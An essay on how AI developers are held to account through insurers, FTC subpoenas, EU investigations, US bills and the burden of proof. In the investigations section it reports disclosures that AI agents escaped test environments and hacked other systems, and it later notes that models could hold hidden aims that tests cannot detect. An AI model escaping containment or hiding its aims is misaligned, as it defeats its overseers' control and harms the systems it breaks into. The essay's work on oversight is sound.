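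Insurers could reward safer developers with cheaper cover. An article in Fortune (2026) argues that they can't do this today because they have no trusted third-party basis for judging catastrophic risk, and that independent verification would allow an insurance market to emerge. This is plausible for losses that an insurer can afford to pay. For larger losses, an insurer's refusal to cover a particular use of AI would at least be a clear warning about that use.

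### Investigations in Washington and Brussels

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. If a developer publicly promises a safeguard and doesn't operate it, the FTC may be able to treat the promise as deception. Its orders can also change conduct directly. In 2023, a settlement barred the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using facial recognition for surveillance for five years, after its system wrongly flagged customers as likely shoplifters.

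CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (October 2026) that the FTC was seeking documents about incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, it also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*. Unlike METR, the FTC can use a subpoena to legally require evidence that a company would prefer to keep private. But a law against deception can encourage companies to promise less, as the Illinois audit can.

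The European Commission has broader powers. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the European market, and fine providers up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum fine would be €300 million, compared with $3 million for a repeat violation of the Illinois law.

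Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. Both had disclosed that AI agents had got out of test environments and hacked other systems. The companies may have a defence, because some lawyers argue that the law's research exemption covers such tests. If they are right, the Commission would have no power over some of the most dangerous activity, which happens before a model reaches any customer.

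These investigations depended partly on disclosure, since regulators cannot ask about incidents they don't know about. But investigations can also discourage disclosure, because a company that sees a rival investigated after a candid report may decide to make its own report vaguer. Legal duties to report incidents reduce that temptation, but only for incidents the law covers.

### Bills before Congress

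No federal law in the United States yet requires developers to act on an outside evaluation. *The strongest AI bills yet*, a December 2026 article in Transformer, compares three proposals that would change this. Each would create a regulator within the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, without overriding stronger state laws.

According to Goyal and colleagues, Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, whose full title includes the words "Independent Evaluation", dates from 23 July. The revised version sets no binding federal safety standards, so the regulator would have to work out what counts as too dangerous. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers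 liable when their models' unintended actions harm third parties. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

Anthropic has circulated a weaker alternative. According to The Next Web, it would let the government block a model only by showing a court that a catastrophic risk was imminent. That would be hard to show before any harm had occurred, since investigators needed three visits to OpenAI to understand an attack that had already happened.

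The power to block a model also depends on tests that can identify a dangerous one. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) warns that it is still very difficult to build evaluations that reliably measure what they are meant to. Even a regulator with strong powers could block a harmless model or approve a harmful one if its tests were poor.

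### Who has to prove what

Some campaigners for a ban on superintelligence think evaluation is a mistake because it shifts the burden of proof. Many leading experts have warned that advanced AI could cause human extinction, so these campaigners argue that a company that wants to build it should have to show that it won't. Evaluation, they say, instead lets the company proceed unless someone demonstrates a danger. Evaluators' work uses charitable and public money, and their presence may reassure people who would otherwise demand a law. Campaigners add that a dangerous result matters only if a law forces the company to respond, and the Belfer study's single binding case suggests that this rarely happens.

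The history of drug regulation shows how much the burden of proof matters. In 1960, an American company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. The law required the company to submit evidence of safety, so Frances Kelsey, the government reviewer, didn't have to prove that the drug was harmful. She repeatedly told the company that its evidence was inadequate, and the application was still pending when doctors abroad linked thalidomide to severe birth defects.

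METR's October verdict on Anthropic resembles Kelsey's because it found the company's evidence inadequate without showing that the models were dangerous. Under a rule like the one for drugs, that finding could have been enough to keep the models off the market. In AI it was only a criticism, and Anthropic could keep selling them.

Defenders of evaluation can reply that the example supports them too. Kelsey's agency needed trained reviewers and accepted tests before it could judge a company's evidence, and lawmakers expanded its powers over decades, often after disasters. Legislators will find it easier to constrain AI if competent evaluators already exist. Evaluations have not stopped California, New York, Illinois and the European Union from passing laws, although none of those laws requires developers to prove that a model is safe before release.

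Companies have also begun to voluntarily accept part of the burden of showing that their systems are safe, by writing safety cases. But the shift is only nominal, because the developer still decides whether its own argument is good enough.

The deeper disagreement is about what should happen while nobody can prove that a frontier model is safe. No test can check an AI model for hidden aims as conclusively as a drug trial can settle most of the important questions about a pill, so strictly requiring proof would amount to banning the development of more capable models, possibly for many years. The campaigners accept this and think the danger justifies it. People who think the danger is smaller, or that a ban would just move the work elsewhere, will prefer a weaker requirement. Evaluations can inform that choice, but under either rule somebody competent will have to check the companies' evidence.
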